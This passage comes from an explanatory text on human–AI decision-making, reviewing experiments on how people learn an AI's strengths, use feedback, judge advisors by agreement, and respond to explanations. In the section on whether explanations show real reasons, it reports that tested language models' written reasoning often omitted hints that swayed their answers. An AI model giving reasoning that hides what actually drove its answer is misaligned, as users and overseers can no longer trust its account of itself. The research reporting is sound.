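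For the third experiment, the researchers designed an intervention to stop people from averaging and get them to depart from the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information. This intervention, shown in the last column of the table, reduced error by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't show how much better the second intervention is.

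Unlike the Stall Catchers players, these participants already had the information that separated good predictions from bad ones. They gained by using it differently. But this method is risky if a manager doesn't know what data the algorithm used. If the data include sales from last year's festival, the forecast may already include part of the festival's effect, and if she adds 40 she will count that part twice.

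### What people expect an AI to find hard

People usually have expectations about where an AI will fail before they work with it. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these expectations with a trivia quiz on art history, video games, cities and maths. Each of 203 crowd workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, which was an AI for some participants and another person for the rest. Two thirds of them then saw both true scores. The partner was better at some topics than others, so participants could look for a pattern in its scores. The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar scores on each topic, so that differences in the estimates would reflect participants' ideas about AI.

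Without feedback, participants expected the AI to outscore them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to outscore them by 0.8. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still expected a high-scoring AI to answer about 0.6 more questions correctly than an equally good person.

To find out whether participants saw different strengths in different topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the score a participant expects from her partner depends on

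perceived ability − perceived difficulty.

The researchers compared a model in which participants perceive the partner as having one ability with a model in which they perceive a separate ability for each topic. The separate-ability model predicted participants' estimates of the AI slightly better. It typically assigned a probability of 18% to the score a participant named, compared with 16% for the single-ability model and 8% for a random guess.

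Participants had therefore learned only a little about the AI's strengths. They expected its abilities in different topics to be correlated far more strongly than a person's. Those with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even for maths and video games, which they had already underestimated. After four rounds, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

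Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that when people don't know how well an AI does a task, they assume it finds hard what humans find hard, which they call human projection. To test this, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests in August 2023, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and it failed about a fifth whether people found them easy or hard, so human difficulty did not predict its errors. Newer models get far more such problems right, but the experiment needs only an AI whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty.

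The 911 participants who judged ChatGPT thought it had about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. A separate group, asked about a randomly chosen person, gave 85% and 30%. The problems' difficulty for humans should not have affected expectations of ChatGPT, but it did, about half as strongly as it affected expectations of a person. Participants were too optimistic about ChatGPT on easy problems and too pessimistic on hard ones. They had not yet seen any of its answers to maths problems, so this was their starting belief and not a failure to learn.

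Kelly and colleagues also found that people rely less on how hard a task is for humans when they judge an AI than when they judge a person. When participants thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions, they lowered their estimates for another person but barely changed them for an AI. The type of task may explain why the effect on estimates for the AI nearly vanished in this experiment. A set of 12 questions mixes easy ones with hard ones, and someone who does badly on art history may put it down to her own ignorance, whereas a long calculation looks hard for anyone.

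### One easy mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux also predicted how projection would affect learning. If people think of an AI as having a general level of ability, they should lower their estimate of that ability more when it fails an easy problem than when it fails a hard one, and raise it more when it solves a hard problem than when it solves an easy one. The following invented numbers show why.

| | Chance of solving an easy problem | Chance of solving a hard problem |
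|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 80% | 50% |
| Weak AI | 50% | 20% |

A weak AI is 2.5 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem (50% versus 20%), but only 1.6 times as likely to fail a hard one (80% versus 50%). These failure rates also mean that success on a hard problem multiplies the odds that the AI is strong by 2.5, while success on an easy one multiplies them by 1.6.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve a hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and then asked about the first problem again. Success on a hard problem raised participants' estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. They acknowledge that part of the larger effect may come from the similarity between hard problems, since success on one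 may look like direct evidence about another.

They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but related, while an answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of them chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but participants were shown only errors.

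### When easy-task errors made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same reaction to an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants first watched ten demonstrations, predicting whether the tool would succeed before seeing each result. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. The errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex, so every participant had a pattern to find.

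Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. If the bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the participant paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Participants got no feedback during this stage.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid $0.23, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid $0.25. This difference was not statistically significant (estimated at $0.01 after rounding, with a standard error of $0.01). The estimate is precise enough that a difference of $0.05, the smallest the researchers had considered meaningful, is unlikely.

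This result can be reconciled with the maths experiment. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so a participant who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Given the numbers in the table above, a failure on an easy task multiplies the odds that the AI is weak by 2.5, and a success on a hard task divides them by 2.5, so together they leave the odds unchanged. A failure on a hard task and a success on an easy task also cancel out, because the first multiplies the odds by 1.6 and the second divides them by 1.6.

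The same thing happens in the simplest form of item response theory, which uses a logistic curve to convert ability minus difficulty into a chance of success. If two AIs attempt the same questions, their estimated abilities depend only on how many they get right. Someone who assumed that questions hard for humans are also hard for the diagram tool could therefore think equally well of it whether its mistakes were on easy or hard questions. Mistakes on easy questions should lower people's opinion more than mistakes on hard ones when people see each mistake in isolation, as the parents did.

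Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation. They distinguish alignment (how well an AI's errors match what users already expect) from clarity (how sure users are about where it fails). Errors on simple diagrams are poorly aligned, but the demonstrations always ran from simplest to most complex or the reverse, which probably made both error patterns clear. A single failure on an easy maths problem leaves people unsure what else the AI might get wrong, so they have to rely more on their prior beliefs.

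The average bid can't show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones. But if the later tasks covered the same range as the demonstrations, that person's average bid could match that of someone who learned the opposite pattern, or only the tool's error rate. To tell these people apart, researchers would have to compare bids for simple diagrams with bids for complex ones within each group.

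### Learning to split the work

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people learn to treat two kinds of task differently. Their 117 participants each assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned after each choice whether the one they chose had solved the problem. Half the problems had a blue label and half had a green one. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

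Participants made a final decision covering 20 more problems. Among those who had used an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave all 20 to the AI. Among those who had used the same AI presented as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave all 20 to the AI.

Most people in both groups therefore found the right division of labour. They had plenty of feedback, and the coloured labels showed which problems belonged together. Some of those who assigned every problem to the AI may have been unlucky, because people did only slightly better than the AI on blue problems. Someone who tried people and the AI on 15 blue problems each would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time.

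This kind of luck should affect both groups equally, so the presentation probably made some difference. Dreyfuss and Raux infer that people project less onto an AI that seems less human. But lower trust in general could have had the same effect, because the AI was so far ahead on green problems that a more cautious participant would have kept using it there and taken back only the blue ones.

### Errors in one task and reliance in another

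A general impression of an AI can also lead people to reject its help where it is good. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, and their decisions to use it depended more on those beliefs than on their confidence in themselves. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested directly whether errors in one task affect delegation in another.

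Their 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they learned in advance that wind mattered most and temperature not at all. For the hard crop, they had to work out the relationship themselves. They studied 20 past rounds showing the AI's errors, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they got no feedback but could delegate either crop to the AI.

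The AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or made large systematic errors on one of them. At its best, it was off by about 2.5 units on average, while participants were off by 8 or 9 on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. Participants should therefore have delegated any crop the AI predicted well, however badly it did on the other. The researchers also varied the unpredictable part of each crop's needs, making it either small and always present or usually absent and sometimes large.

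| Crop the AI predicts well | Unpredictable variation | Delegated when AI is also good at the other crop | Delegated when AI is bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

When the AI did badly on the hard crop, participants delegated the easy one about 11 points less often, even though its performance on the easy crop was just as good. Errors on the easy crop did not significantly change how often participants delegated the hard one in one condition, and raised it by 11 points in the other, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. The AI's failures on the easy crop may have made its success on the hard one stand out.

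Participants largely judged the AI separately on each crop. Even after seeing it fail on the easy crop, they let it handle the hard crop at least 73% of the time. The AI's error pattern depended on the name of the crop, and participants could look up its past errors on each crop during practice, so they had much less to remember than the Stall Catchers players.

But good information didn't always lead to good decisions. When variation was rare and large, errors on the hard crop did not significantly change participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy one, yet participants still delegated the easy crop less. Even when the AI was excellent at both crops, participants made about half of the easy predictions themselves, with an average error roughly three times the AI's.

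### When different strengths help

Some Stall Catchers players did better with the AI than either did alone, apparently without needing a mental model of the AI. The researchers grouped participants by their accuracy without the AI, and the middle group of 33 averaged 68%. Eight of them worked with the AI that raised false alarms. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, above the AI's 75%, and six of the eight beat the AI. Only 5 of the 13 whose AI missed stalls beat it, and only 2 of the 12 whose AI made both errors equally.

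These players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalls. The false-alarm AI caught 19 of every 20 stalls, and most of its errors were on flowing vessels, which the players could judge well themselves. But the group is small, and across all 58 participants the type of AI made no significant difference to accuracy.

Participants' most commonly described strategy was to follow the AI when they were unsure. This takes no knowledge of where the AI fails, but it works well only if the AI tends to be right when the person is in doubt. All four middle-group players who used the strategy with the false-alarm AI finished above 75%. Four of the five who used it with the balanced AI did worse than they had alone.

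The strategy also works only if people are more likely to doubt the AI when it is wrong. The weakest players were right 51% of the time alone, about as often as a coin toss, and followed nearly two thirds of the AI's wrong advice. With the AI's help they reached 67%, still below its own accuracy. The strongest players already knew most of the answers, so they could tell good advice from bad. They followed about 90% of the AI's right advice and only a fifth of its wrong advice, but they scored 88% with or without it.

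Inkpen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people and an AI made largely the same mistakes, which limited how much confidence scores could improve their joint decisions. Even when a person and an AI have different strengths, the person needs some sign of which to trust. The labels on crops and maths problems provided one. For some Stall Catchers players, the sign was their own doubt.

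A developer can sometimes make players' doubts more useful by changing how readily the AI flags a stall. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed stalls. That would suit players who tend to overlook stalls but would be wrong for players who often see stalls that aren't there, so the developer has to know both the players' error pattern and the AI's.

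## Being shown the right answer after each case

The Stall Catchers players saw the right answer after each of 40 videos, yet few could later say which kind of error their AI made. The feedback still gave them information that the AI's recommendations alone did not. Without feedback, a person who disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question knows that one of them is wrong but not which, and if they agree, both may be wrong. Seeing the right answer each time can teach her how accurate she and the AI are and how often they make the same mistake.

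When a person chooses between her own answer and the AI's, only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 30 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 20 of those and she is right in 10. She would have done better by always deferring to the AI than by always keeping her own answer. If she also notices that nearly all of the 10 cases she got right were of one kind, she has found the part of the AI's error pattern that is useful to her.

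### Agreement as a substitute

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people who never see the right answer judge an AI by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. To test this, they asked 301 crowd workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer, but they were never told the right answer.

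People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, though most had been wrong on six of them. Lu and Yin scripted three models, each right on 14 of the 20 cases, and gave each participant one model.

| Cases where the model agreed with most people | Right where most people were right (14 cases) | Right where most people were wrong (6 cases) | Cases that the model or most people got right |
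|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The model that always agreed with the majority could not have corrected any of the majority's mistakes. The model that agreed least was right on all six cases that most people got wrong, so it could have helped them most.

Participants then judged ten cases that the pilot group had been unsure about, and all three models made the same predictions on these cases. Participants who had worked with the model that had agreed with them most switched to its answer most often, about half a standard deviation more than those whose model had agreed with them least. They also believed their model was more accurate. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement had raised their general trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

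Judging an advisor by agreement isn't foolish. If a person is right with probability h, an AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
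| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree much more often with the better of two AIs. If she is only guessing, she will agree with both equally often. If a misconception makes her wrong on 70% of some kind of question, she will agree less with the better AI and so trust the worse one. If h is the share of questions she gets right, each extra point of AI accuracy changes the agreement rate by 2h − 1 points, which is negative whenever she is wrong more often than right. Judging an AI by how often it agrees with her therefore fails on the questions where she most needs help. It can also fail on other questions if the AI shares her mistakes, as Lu and Yin's model that agreed with people most often did.

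In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases (either 50% or 80%) before the last ten. That single figure then affected how much participants relied on the model, and agreement no longer did. Agreement would still have been a clue to how much each model could add.

People may also learn nothing from a long run of cases without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people saw 160 photographs of faces. They estimated the chance that each person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most participants would have done better by accepting every verdict.

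Participants' accuracy and the way they revised their estimates did not change noticeably over the 160 rounds. At the end, they put the AI's accuracy at 67% on average. Half of them had learned at the start that it was about 76%, but that half still put it at 68%. These are averages, so some individuals may have learned while others got worse. There was also no comparison group that received feedback.

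The formula suggests why agreement would have been a poor guide here. Someone who is right 61.8% of the time would agree with this AI on about 56% of faces if their errors were independent, compared with 50% for an AI that guessed. Over 160 faces, luck typically moves the agreement rate by about 4 points, so even a participant who kept a perfect tally could easily have mistaken this AI for one that guessed.

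### Five conversations with a chatbot

Jones and colleagues tested what feedback added when a chatbot's agreement with participants showed nothing about whether it was right. In the first four conversations, the chatbot agreed with each participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, and those answers were right half the time. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two, or in none. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

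Their four experiments varied the feedback, the choice of the last question and the kind of advisor.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Followed after 4 right out of 4 | Followed after 2 right out of 4 | Followed after 0 right out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
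| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. Students who had seen the correct answers followed the always-right chatbot on this question much more often than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, about nine in ten followed the chatbot regardless of its record. These students still rated the always-right chatbot as mistaken less often than the others, so they had some sense of its quality, but this didn't affect whether they followed it.

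The two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in other ways. To rule this out, the third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The researchers also chose a last question that each student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, students followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

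The chatbot was always wrong in that last conversation, so all four figures measure overreliance. Feedback reduced overreliance by 27 points when the chatbot had been unhelpful and increased it by 29 points when the chatbot had been helpful. Averaged over the two groups, people accepted the false answer about as often with feedback as without it. Feedback taught people how far to trust the chatbot in general, which made them worse off when a good advisor made a mistake.

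Students whose chatbot had been right on all four earlier questions had good reason to defer to it on the fifth. The researchers had picked the questions so that two of each student's own four confident answers would be wrong, and the feedback had shown students those errors.

Some students got just a hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. They followed the advice far less often than students who had a conversation, but feedback helped them tell good hints from bad ones in much the same way. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may have learned whether the advisor's answer was a useful clue without developing anything like personal trust in the advisor.

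In the fourth experiment, 263 people took advice from either a chatbot or another participant, and all received feedback. The chatbot was much more persuasive when its record was perfect than when it had been right half the time (90% against 55%), but a perfect record barely helped human advisors. The last piece of advice was true for about half of the participants, so the experiment could test whether they could tell true advice from false. They followed human advisors 65% of the time when the advice was true and 33% when it was false, and the chatbot 78% and 63% of the time. The chatbot gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Any difference between true and false advice must have come from the arguments, since the advisor's record was unrelated to which side was true.

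None of these experiments tests whether people can learn an error pattern. The chatbot's errors were not tied to any kind of question, as they would have been if it were reliable on physics but very poor on probability. Even with such a pattern, participants would have needed many more than four cases to find it.

### More trust, little more accuracy

In Jones and colleagues' study, feedback told participants whether each piece of advice was right. Forecasts are harder to judge, because the less likely outcome sometimes follows a good forecast. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people estimated the chance that couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants judged 12 couples without help, then judged the same couples again with forecasts from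 an AI that had been about 79% accurate in testing. Some learned what had happened after judging each couple. Some also saw a chart of which features influenced the AI's forecasts, either in general or for that couple.

The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the AI's forecast:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast).

This is the weight w from the shop manager's example, but here it can be below 0 or above 1. If someone starts at 40% and the AI's estimate is 60%, moving past that estimate to 70% gives a weight of 1.5, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. Moving away from it to 30% gives −0.5, which they call contradicting.

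Feedback raised the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Forecasting error fell by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the reduction could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of chart had a reliable effect on trust or any detectable effect on accuracy, and adding a chart to feedback did not help either.

With feedback, people overshot the AI's forecast in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and contradicted it in 7%, up from 3%. Ahn and colleagues blame both for the disappointing gain in accuracy. They are surely right about contradicting, which made forecasts worse, but overshooting is harder to fault. They scored a forecast by its distance from the outcome, counting a second date as 100% and no second date as 0%. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, a forecast of 70% will be off by 42 points on average,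 while a forecast of 100% will be off by only 30. Exaggerating can therefore improve the score, and participants who went somewhat past the AI's forecast did reduce their error. Only those who moved at least twice as far as the AI suggested began to lose the benefit. However, participants were paid according to the squared distance, which in this example is smallest on average for a forecast of 70%.

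If a participant moved her forecast towards the AI's and her first forecast then turned out to be closer to the outcome, she trusted the AI much less on later couples and often moved in the opposite direction from its advice. Even perfect advice will produce many such disappointments. Suppose she gives a couple a 50% chance of a second date, the AI correctly says 70%, and she accepts this. Three times in ten there will be no second date, and her first forecast will look better than the AI's. A person has to see many outcomes to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one, and these participants saw 12.

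### The 74 studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, asked whether a lack of opportunities to learn might explain the poor average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They reviewed the experiments in that meta-analysis, which they count as 74 studies, and found that the typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition, and three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

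Berger and colleagues then compared synergy, their word for complementarity, with and without feedback. As in the original analysis, a positive g means that the pair did better than the better partner alone. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, each of which has a 95% chance of containing the true value under their statistical model.

| Comparisons included | Without feedback | With feedback |
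|---|---|---|
| All 370 | g = −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | g = 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| The 172 in which the AI gave explanations | g = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | g = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all the comparisons, there is weak evidence that feedback makes a difference (estimated difference 0.34, interval −0.01 to 0.69). The evidence is stronger among comparisons with explanations, where the estimated difference is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) and the data favour models in which feedback matters over models in which it doesn't by about 21 to 1. The researchers found no evidence that feedback mattered without explanations. They suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the right answer and so learn when the AI's reasons are good.

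That is plausible, but only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and their interval includes zero. The evidence is fairly clear that pairs did badly with explanations alone, but much less clear that they did well when they also got feedback.

The result is also correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, people and AI did better together when the people were the stronger partner, and researchers who provide feedback may happen to choose such tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adjusting for one other characteristic of the studies each time, and the effects kept the same direction. This is some reassurance, but with only ten feedback studies, a combination of characteristics could still account for the difference.

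Ahn and colleagues assigned both feedback and explanations at random and found no sign that the two worked better together. Random assignment makes their experiments a better test of cause and effect than a comparison between studies, but they covered only one task, speed-dating forecasts, with noisy outcomes and very few cases. An explanation of such a forecast may give people little to check, whereas someone who sees that an AI called a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it could learn a rule to use next time.

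Berger and colleagues point out that their figures may understate the effect of feedback, because most studies reported average accuracy over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had a chance to learn. In three studies with records of individual cases, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals. This fits Hullman and colleagues' complaint that many experiments give participants too little information to find the best response.

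### Learning the task

Feedback can raise joint accuracy without teaching people anything about the AI, because it teaches them the task. A trainee who sees the correct diagnosis after every scan should become better at reading scans. If the trainee and an AI become more accurate together, researchers need to find out whether the trainee has learned when to reject the AI's advice or has become more accurate even without it.

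In an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026), participants practised a diagnostic task with an AI's advice alone, with advice and a confidence score, or with feedback after each case. They then judged 70 cases unaided. In 30 of these, the right answer depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data from 221 participants.

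| Later unaided accuracy | Advice | Advice and confidence score | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, the feedback group did about 8 points better than the advice group (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15) and 10 points better than the group with confidence scores (3 to 16). Cabitza and Vicente take this as a sign that participants had gained knowledge they could use on their own.

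Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues are more cautious, because the right answer to every hidden-criterion case was "yes". People who had only become more willing to say yes would score higher on these cases without recognising the criterion. Such a shift could also explain the feedback group's lower accuracy on the other 40 cases, if the right answer to some of them was "no". Overall accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups. A test with both "yes" and "no" hidden-criterion cases would separate these explanations, because a general readiness to say yes would then cause as many errors as it prevented. The comparison also assumes that the groups were alike at the start, as they would have been under random assignment.

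### When outcomes mislead

In laboratory experiments, participants usually get feedback immediately and on every case. Jones and colleagues note that ordinary chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback. They mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear. When someone follows a chatbot's advice about a job application and doesn't get the job, the advice may have been bad, or there may have been a stronger candidate. Some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

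Lu and Yin give university admissions and long-term investment as examples of slow feedback. An admissions officer who learns in June how last year's students did must remember or look up what the AI recommended for each of them and what she thought at the time. If the developer has updated the AI since then, she is learning the error pattern of a version she no longer uses.

Another problem with admissions, which Lu and Yin also mention, is that the university never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. To see how this affects someone trying to learn an AI's error pattern, suppose a loan officer follows an AI's recommendations on 1,000 applications.

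| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends lending | 500 | 50 |
| AI recommends refusing | 100 | 350 |

The AI is right about 850 applicants, or 85%. But the officer sees outcomes only for the 550 loans she makes, of which 500 are repaid, so the AI appears to be right 91% of the time. She can study the 50 bad loans to learn what kinds of borrower it wrongly accepts, but she can't learn what kinds it wrongly refuses, even if all 100 of those applicants are self-employed and the pattern would be obvious from the full table.

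More experience won't help her, because every further case is missing the same information. She could find out only by lending to some of the people the AI wants to refuse, but 78% of those loans would go bad, and she might reasonably decide that this costs too much. A bank could limit the cost by approving a small random sample of refused applicants, which would show where the AI is too strict without relying on any one officer's hunches.

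Selective feedback can also make a wrong belief permanent. A loan officer who wrongly refuses every restaurant owner will never see the repaid loans that would have changed her mind. The same could happen in the assembly-line game to players who overrode Marvin too often.

Learning is even harder when a single outcome depends on several advisors. Suppose two AIs are each right 80% of the time, independently, and a plan works only if both are right. The plan will fail 36% of the time. After a failure, the chance that a given AI was wrong is only 56%, so a person who always blames the same one will be mistaken about 44% of failures.

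Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied delayed feedback with a naval battle game. Each of the 26 participants played six games, commanding five aircraft. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the participant's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Each game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a single score.

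The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. A player who noticed this could have scored higher by overriding that AI. Yet after a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and changed the timing of their attack instead, usually by sending aircraft later. They made this change much less often after good games.

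Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions, and attribute this to the delayed outcome and the presence of two advisors. The behaviour fits that account, but every participant had two advisors and one final score, so the experiment can't show that either feature caused it. Players may instead have become more cautious after a loss, and holding back an attack feels cautious even when it does little good. Scoring defence and attack separately after each minute would help to distinguish the two explanations. If players still changed their attack after a failure of defence, the shared score would not be the cause.

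## Explanations of single recommendations

Outcome feedback comes too late to change the decision it concerns. An explanation comes with the recommendation, so it could help a person reject wrong advice before acting on it. The usual argument for explanations makes three claims:

- An explanation shows how the AI reached its answer.
- If the answer is wrong, the explanation usually looks wrong too.
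- People notice this and reject the advice.

Sometimes all three claims hold. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung, a radiologist can see that it reacted to something irrelevant. But experiments have found problems with each claim.

### Do explanations show the real reasons?

Many explanations are approximations. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a complex AI's behaviour around one case and lists the features that matter most in that model. If the fit is poor, the list will be misleading.

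A language model's written explanation may leave out something that influenced its answer. In tests reported in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models answered questions that came with hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 51% of cases. Not every omission is misleading, since a model may have ignored the hint. The models followed the hint in about 65 of 220 cases, and in 11 of those they mentioned its influence only under further questioning. Instructing the models to acknowledge hints raised the rate of mentions to 86%, but they then followed hints more often (53% of cases, up from 30%) and their accuracy fell from 44% to 28%.

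### A formula in full view

People can miss an AI's mistake even when the explanation is completely accurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total predicted apartment prices with a model's help. The model, a simple formula, used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. All versions made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's decisions had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

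In the main version, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment was like, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. Anyone who thought about the formula could have seen that this was too much.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistake about the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't.

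The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When participants estimated every price before they met the model, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The disadvantage also disappeared when an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. But the message would have helped anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms for any reason, so this result doesn't prove that the formula had caused the oversight by overloading people.

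### Plausible but wrong

An AI can also reach a wrong answer for a reason that looks good. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly classifies the review as positive may highlight the praise, and the highlighting won't look wrong because the review does contain that praise.

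The opposite problem is a right answer with a bad explanation. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look flawed for 40% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. In 100 cases, 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones will have flawed-looking explanations. A person who rejects all 20 and answers those cases herself will do better only if she is right more than 60% of the time on them. If she is right less often than that, she should accept the advice despite the bad explanation.

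People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

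### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In many early experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so explanations could raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

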